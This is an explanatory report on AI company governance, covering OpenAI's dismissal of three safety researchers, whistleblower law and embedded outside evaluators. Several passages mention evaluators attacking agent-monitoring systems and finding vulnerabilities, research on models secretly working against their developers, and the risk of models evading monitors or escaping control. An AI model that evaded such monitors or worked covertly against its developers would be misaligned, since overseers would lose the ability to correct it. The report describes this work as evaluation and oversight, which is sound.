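If there is good reason for the search, whoever approves it can limit it to messages about the board discussion sent between that discussion and the article. The technician would pass on only those messages, so the chief executive wouldn't also find out which employees had been telling the director about safety problems. Executives can't dismiss a director, so the board or whoever elects its members would decide on any consequences.

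The rule must also cover searches of other people's accounts for a director's messages. Outside directors may use their own email accounts, which the company can't read, so an executive who wants to know what a director has written could search the accounts of every employee who might have received it. If the rule protects only the director's account, this search would need no special approval, even though it would turn up many of the same messages and expose more people.

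The chief executive could also hire outside investigators, like those HP and Credit Suisse used, so the same approvals should apply before the company pays outsiders to investigate a director or an employee. The finance department would need to know this rule, because it might be the only part of the company to see the invoice.

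## Investigations of staff who inform overseers, and their legal protection

Boards and outside assessors depend on employees for information. Executives can dismiss employees who write to a director, even though they can't dismiss the director. A company's investigators also have to find out who is passing its secrets to outsiders. An engineer who describes a model's weaknesses to an outside evaluator could be helping with a safety check, leaking a trade secret, or both.

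Since October 2026 OpenAI has been in a dispute of this kind with three safety researchers whom it dismissed.

### The leak inquiry

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni wanted AI companies to preserve the "chain of thought", the working notes a model writes as it reasons, because monitors read them to catch misbehavior. Jasmine Wang campaigned for "pacing", which means slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up.

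Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times, the scope of METR's work caused friction inside OpenAI. Management wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR wouldn't get enough access. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to help read the logs. Korbak talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

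Balesni was in touch with Greenblatt about something else. Each had written a proposal for companies to avoid model designs that hide the reasoning. Balesni says he discussed his with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He also says he removed company secrets before sharing it.

On September 1 the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company began a leak inquiry. Its investigators questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats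 with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for the source, since a model's internal design is among a developer's most valuable secrets. But a personal phone can also contain messages to a lawyer, a regulator or a director. It is unclear what limits the investigators respected, or whether the researchers could have refused and kept their jobs.

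About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to October 1.

### Three accounts of the reasons

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that he got no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

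Balesni says OpenAI told him in an exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean he was accused of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. In the NPR report *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ), he invites the company to put any specific concerns in writing and predicts that it won't.

Wang's case has little to do with evaluators. She says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she once had permission to use the inbox for recruiting and asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, but it didn't. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI later told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, which could mean it objected to something she did with the contents.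 Wang says she didn't share them with anyone.

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni also mention rumours about a "shared board-level memo" in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and say that OpenAI never raised this with them. If the company suspected one of them of passing on such a memo, they had no chance to answer the suspicion.

### The letter and the reply

The researchers sent the letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and published it on October 8. In it, they denied being the source for The Information and said they had acted within the working norms of the time. They did not ask for their jobs back. They urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor models, set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and keep its promise to bring in outside assessors.

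OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day, in a note quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals were connected to raising safety concerns, and said they agreed the industry should keep its models monitorable. OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

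The company did not tell CBS News what kind of information the researchers had mishandled, or how. It is also unclear who made the final decision, whether the inquiry found The Information's source, and whether the Safety and Security Committee looked at the case. The committee oversees management, but managers gave the public answer to the letter.

OpenAI may have decent reasons for saying so little. Employers usually keep personnel matters private, and a full explanation might reveal the secret the company was trying to protect. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have fired people for advocacy alone, since 394 employees signed the petition on pacing. But vague charges that nobody can test would also be useful to a company that wanted to remove its most effective critics. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni says part of him hopes that the firings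 were just the result of a badly run investigation by people who were short of sleep after a hard summer.

Because the messages disappeared, neither the researchers nor OpenAI can use those chats to show whether the researchers shared anything secret. Korbak calls the disappearing-message setting a basic security practice, and it does protect people whose phones are stolen.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on October 29 to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and wanted answers by November 13 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any.

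The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Casar hadn't mentioned warnings from two employees, for which they now cited a newspaper. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, the employees had reportedly told executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time.

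### The dismissals of 2024

Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. In April 2024, the company dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

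Aschenbrenner disputes the charge. He says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI used this as a pretext after he took concerns about its security to the board. The blogger thezvi finds this credible, and points out that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner which action it fired him for. This made the company look worse, because outsiders could judge whether the offence was serious. OpenAI may have learned to give fewer details.

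The resemblance between the two cases is a reason to examine the second more closely, but it can't establish what happened. The same pattern would appear at an employer that often uses leak inquiries against critics, or at one whose safety researchers often talk to outsiders and sometimes say too much.

### How an independent person could check

Someone could have checked the evidence without either side publishing it. Giving each researcher written reasons before the final decision would have helped most. An employee can admit, explain or refute a specific charge, such as "You used an unapproved app on these dates to send this document to this person." Wang could have produced her requests to remove the email access, and Balesni could have named whoever authorised his conversations with Greenblatt. Notes written at the time would also protect the company against the suspicion that it thought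 of its reasons afterwards.

An outside investigator would matter most in Korbak's case, because management judged whether he had told METR too much after arguing with him about how much METR should see. A company can avoid this conflict of interest by dividing the powers of an investigation, or by hiring a law firm that answers to independent directors. But outside investigators aren't enough if staff are afraid to talk to them. Before Altman rejoined OpenAI's board in March 2024, an inquiry found that his conduct did not require his removal. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

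A board committee could then read the confidential file and announce only whether the evidence supported the dismissals. It should ask how OpenAI treated the other people the investigators questioned. If some of them had used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference. If it had also dismissed people who had never campaigned for anything, its account would look much stronger. Any director who had discussed Balesni's proposal with him would be a witness and would have to leave the review to others.

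Directors can't review every dismissal at a large company, but they could review those of employees who had recently raised a safety concern or worked with an outside assessor. Some people who expected to lose their jobs would probably raise a concern just to qualify, but they would gain only a review. In urgent cases, the company could suspend someone's access while the committee read the file, much as eBay put its head of security on leave.

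**Rules on contact with assessors** would have prevented part of the argument. According to the researchers' letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies while METR's investigation was under way. Anthropic has since told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. Researchers can follow that rule without guessing, although it stops them from sharing information on the subject at the centre of OpenAI's leak inquiry.

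Clear rules can also discourage people from speaking. OpenAI has approved a list of employees who may talk to Apollo Research, one of the organisations now assessing its models. The assessors must notify OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They can ask to interview people who aren't on the list. But employees who want to report something without management knowing can't do so through the assessors, and these employees may have the most important things to say. Wang has said she is worried that staff will be too afraid to tell assessors what is going on.

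### What California protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, protects some employees who report dangers from AI. It passed in 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) classifies those with annual revenue above $500 million as "large" frontier developers, which have extra duties.

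The strongest protection goes to a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harmful thefts of a model's weights and losses of control over a model that hurt someone. Red-team members almost certainly qualify. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, suggests that a broad reading would also include everyone who works on information security, but a court may have to decide. That reading would cover an insider-risk investigator who guards the weights.

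A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A model must also bring it about by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

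The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. Even that is difficult to establish for a technology whose risks are hard to estimate, and LawAI worries that the threshold will deter people from reporting. A critic quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* complained that legislators had "winnowed" the protections down to certain people and certain threats.

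According to the law's text, as published by FindLaw, the employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The company can't punish the employee for such a report, or prohibit it by policy or contract.

That list doesn't name independent directors. A full board clearly has authority over a company's staff, but one director acting alone may not. Protection is less certain for reports to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, because it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, not the company. A researcher who went to its chair would probably have a good argument for protection, but shouldn't have to depend on winning that argument. Legislators could fix this by adding directors to the list.

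A large frontier developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. Each month, it must tell the person who made a report how the investigation is going. At least every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except that an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing doesn't receive that report. Directors therefore hear about problems without having to ask, which OpenAI's own safety framework doesn't guarantee. But officers are executives, so an executive who wants to launch a risky model will see a complaint about it unless the employee accuses that executive of wrongdoing.

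Anonymity may not last long. If only six people saw the test result mentioned in a report, a leak-tracing tool could give the company those six names in minutes. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly prohibit a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

An employee who sues has to show that the protected report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. A company that did not record its reasons at the time may struggle to meet this demanding standard. A judge can also order temporary relief, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence.

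California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for a violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. A lawsuit could cost the company much more, and it would let lawyers demand internal messages that the company prefers to keep private.

Employees outside the covered group still have California's general whistleblower law, which protects anyone on staff who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. Since SB 53 makes it illegal to publish materially false statements about catastrophic risk, any employee can report such a statement under this law. Contractors don't have these protections, even though developers often hire them for red-team work. An earlier version of SB 53 covered contractors, but legislators removed them, according to a California Assembly committee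 analysis.

These laws offer little protection to a security investigator who refuses to be used against the board. Suppose an executive orders a search of employees' messages to find out who has been talking to a director, and the investigator warns that director. The search poses no risk of catastrophe, and if it is also legal, as it may well be, the warning does not concern a subject these laws cover.

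### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally included broader protections. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. The amended version she signed in March 2026 dropped that entire section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also dropped a yearly independent audit. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

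New York's general whistleblower law, Labor Law Section 740, still protects workers in the state and is in some ways better than SB 53. The law, reproduced in the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*, covers former employees and independent contractors. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of victims. Workers can report to a supervisor or to a public body, which explicitly includes members of Congress. Under SB 53, it is uncertain whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority".

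Before going to a public body, a New York worker normally has to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. Exceptions include imminent danger and cases where the worker reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. A court can order the employer to reinstate the worker and, if the violation was willful, to pay punitive damages. But it can also make the worker pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis.

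LawAI notes that the European Union's general whistleblower directive also protects family members. Similar protection would be useful in San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The EU's AI Act also requires whistleblower protections at AI companies, according to The Information. These rules presumably matter most to staff employed in Europe.

The United States has federal rules against punishing employees who report wrongdoing, but Congress has been slow to write any specifically for AI. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) described federal AI proposals as stalled in January. The House Democrats who wrote to Altman in October asked for a voluntary promise, which would have been less necessary if a federal law clearly covered the researchers. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, which could weaken existing protections.

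### Would these laws protect a talk with METR?

Suppose an OpenAI safety researcher tells METR that the company left its worst test results out of a safety report. The researcher is a covered employee and reasonably believes that the omission breaks SB 53, so the subject of the disclosure qualifies for protection. But SB 53 doesn't protect a disclosure to METR, because METR is not the attorney general or a federal authority, it has no authority over the researcher, and its staff are not OpenAI employees. California's general whistleblower law doesn't cover the disclosure because METR isn't a government agency, and New York's law has the same gap.

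| Who hears the report | SB 53 (covered employees) | California's general law | New York's general law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's manager | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| State attorney general | Protected | Protected | Protected, usually after telling a supervisor |
| Member of Congress | Unclear | Protected if part of an official inquiry; otherwise unclear | Protected, usually after telling a supervisor |
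| One independent director | Depends on the director's authority over the employee | Depends on the director's authority over the employee | Depends on whether the director counts as a supervisor |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Journalist or the public | Not explicitly protected | Not explicitly protected | Not explicitly protected |

A company's decision to invite in an outside evaluator doesn't obviously change the legal protection of employees who talk to that evaluator. SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it doesn't protect employees for talking to them. The evaluators aren't protected from retaliation either, so a company could respond to an unwelcome report by not hiring the evaluator again.

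The three researchers might still have a claim based on what they said inside the company. Korbak and Balesni warned colleagues and superiors that new designs could make models impossible to monitor, which is relevant to a model escaping control. They would have to persuade a court that this was a specific and substantial danger rather than a general worry about the technology's future, and that the warnings contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway for breaking its rules on information. Wang's support for pacing was public, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public statements.

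Legislators could protect disclosures to outside evaluators, but only those a developer has already brought in, and only about the subjects they are there to assess. METR has people who can judge whether a red-team test was adequate, and the attorney general's office may not. There is a reasonable case for keeping evaluators off the list, because if the law protected disclosures to any nonprofit, an employee could give a company's designs to whichever group seemed most sympathetic, and a spy could claim to have done the same. With the narrower protection, the extra risk of a leak would be fairly small, since the evaluators would already have promised to keep secrets.

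### The companies' own policies

A company can promise more than the law requires, but developers' promises are hard to compare. Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy provided for anonymous reports to the responsible scaling officer, which was more specific than xAI's general promise to protect whistleblowers. OpenAI updated its whistleblower policy after Anthropic took similar steps, according to The Information, which said in its headline that OpenAI had outdone Anthropic. The value of any such policy depends on how well reports are investigated, and OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers is largely about an investigation.

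The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group founded in Berlin, ran a campaign asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and one of the companies sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares. The Information also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the Assembly's analysis.

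The most useful additions to these policies would deal with the security unit. A developer could forbid its investigators to search for the author of an anonymous safety report, and have someone outside the unit check the search logs for violations. It could also promise not to punish staff for giving an invited assessor accurate information within the agreed subjects, even if the information embarrasses the company. Under that rule, Korbak's case would have depended on what he told METR and Greenblatt, and OpenAI would have had to identify that information.

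## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to non-public systems, records and staff. They might read a red team's findings before an executive has edited them. Their access usually depends on the developer's chief executive, although their salary does not. Korbak had to judge what he could tell METR while OpenAI was still writing its rules on this. Anthropic and OpenAI have since signed agreements with several embedded evaluators.

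### A trial run and two pledges

OpenAI already used outside assessors, mostly to test models. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their work as evaluating frontier models to check the company's claims about dangerous abilities and safeguards. Assessors can do much of that from their own offices.

In a July 2026 pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks to attack the system that monitors the company's AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they had no independent right to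 reveal what OpenAI redacted.

METR separately conducted what it calls a brief investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Balesni recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He said he asked colleagues why, since Sam Altman had already promised far more access, and nobody had a good answer.

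Altman made that promise on September 12, the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman said evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

The companies' negotiators were more cautious. As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Ideas for preventing this included having staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded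 at one developer from working at another at the same time.

The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. But an engineer who knows that a manager cut a finding from a report is unlikely to tell evaluators about it with an observer from management in the room, particularly after OpenAI's October dismissals.

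### The White House accord

On September 29 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and afterwards.
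2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both the internal and external checkers.

On paper, red-team findings could therefore reach independent directors without passing through the chief executive, but under the accord the chief executive still controls budgets and dismissals.

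The accord is also voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, but the accord names no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so for now each company can choose its own.

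In early December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. An auditor hired in the last week of December would have little to report at a January meeting.

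### Accenture and the question of payment

On September 18, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator and would test its models and their safeguards. The evaluators are supposed to follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys models, talk directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Anthropic said the details were still being worked out.

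The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use Anthropic's models. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. A report that made Claude look dangerous could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Wackenhut had a similar conflict of interest at nuclear plants.

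On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said evaluators should not belong to a frontier developer, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture's consulting work is hard to reconcile with the condition about other business. But Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, and it knows how companies use AI. The deal also isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in evaluators with fewer ties.

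METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It secured about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, and developers give it free use of their models. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties could make METR's people sympathetic to Anthropic, but payment from Anthropic would give them a more direct reason to be lenient.

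### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is building a system that gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact information from what they publish, but they can challenge the redactions in public. Evaluators in the third tier also get access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

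In mid-October METR became the only evaluator in the third tier. Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It has encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

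METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions in narrow categories, which UA.News lists as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. NDTV reports that METR can't see these three kinds of information.

The right to dispute redactions is valuable because readers learn that something was removed and whether METR agrees with removing it. The OpenAI trial in July lacked this protection, so readers of the summary couldn't tell how much OpenAI had removed.

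SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Starting new evaluators with less of both makes sense, since Anthropic can't yet know how well they keep secrets. But an evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to be gentle in its first report, and Anthropic can also refuse to let it publish that report.

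### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Most of their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

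METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a much broader survey. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a startup that studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

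According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps engineers fix a training run is in a poor position to judge the result independently.

| Developer and assessor | Size or length | Subject | Contact with staff | Publication | Who pays |
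|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six people | Risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No approval needed; METR can dispute redactions publicly | METR |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | Unclear | One chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Anthropic must approve | Unclear |
| Anthropic: Faculty (Accenture) | Unclear | Models, safeguards and safety commitments | Direct, under the plan | Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators | Anthropic |
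| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models secretly work against developers | Employees OpenAI has approved | Two reports, with redactions Apollo can describe | Unclear |
| OpenAI: METR | Unclear | Misbehaviour in one training run | Unclear | Unclear | METR |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers who can explain the tests | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI | Unclear |
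| OpenAI: Goodfire | Unclear | Training runs and the inner workings of models | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Some findings | Unclear |

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically impossible, insecure or harmful to its intellectual property, but it has promised not to withhold information just because it is unflattering.

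Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it can verify the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer says that OpenAI dropped a worrying test from a safety report. Apollo can look for the test in the records it has access to. If it finds nothing, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but asking for confirmation could reveal to management what an employee said and perhaps who said it.

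Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's Slack. Without Slack access, an evaluator can't see staff arguing about a finding before a manager settles it. OpenAI answered that embedded assessment has no common standards yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen.

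None of this amounts to the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, and they probably do, because the accord requires less than Altman promised. The agreements are only a first phase. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models, which would bring an outsider much closer to learning who can ignore a red team's findings.

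### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The best evidence so far of what outsiders can learn with high access is a METR report of November 5, 2026. METR studied how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, because very fast progress could produce dangerous abilities before anyone is ready for them. It spent about 11 weeks on the question, from August 12 to October 29.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said this project began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Its terms therefore differed from those of METR's October agreement.

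METR interviewed staff and saw data on several stages of training, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report, gives the main finding: Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most METR staff on the project held this view, but they disagreed about parts of the evidence.

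A calculation from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

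METR's high level of access clearly affected its answer. Its figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had previously published because it included newer models that the company hadn't released. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, which an outsider who could read only that version would have had trouble discovering.

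In informal Slack polls, employees who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

After 11 weeks, METR was still unsure about some important questions. It saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would stop progress in the following year. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of these limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information. An evaluator with only three weeks might never have revised its first view.

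### What Anthropic redacted

Under the terms of this project, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible limits to further progress. METR published a table showing which key evidence it could discuss.

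ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's McCandlish acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

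METR complained that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal for such an important question. Much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same data, which outsiders cannot examine.

McCandlish's argument is good for withholding technical methods but weaker for withholding numbers that show how fast Anthropic is moving, though some of those might also reveal where the progress comes from. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it ordinary commercial reasons to keep secrets. A second outside expert could read the redacted evidence in confidence and tell the public whether it supports METR's conclusions, without revealing the details to rivals.

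Under its October agreement with METR, Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information. Data on computing power or benchmark scores doesn't obviously belong in any of them, so METR's first report as an embedded evaluator should show whether Anthropic accepts losing its broader right to redact.

A finding that progress has accelerated doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything either. The evaluator can say publicly that a company has passed a threshold, but the company decides whether it agrees. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's scaling policy and thought the company had already passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

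### Can evaluators see the security and red-team units?

Embedded evaluators can see much of what a model red team does. METR's six employees have about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, who presumably read red-team results. Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI's staff use. An evaluator in either role could find that a team had tested the wrong thing, and one with enough access could compare a draft with the published report, as METR did with the two versions of the risk report.

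Outside evaluators have also tested some of the tools that guard against insiders. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The July trial at OpenAI was similar, and both addressed the risk that a model might evade the monitors. An expert in AI agents may not think to ask the separate question of whether an executive could use a monitoring system against an employee.

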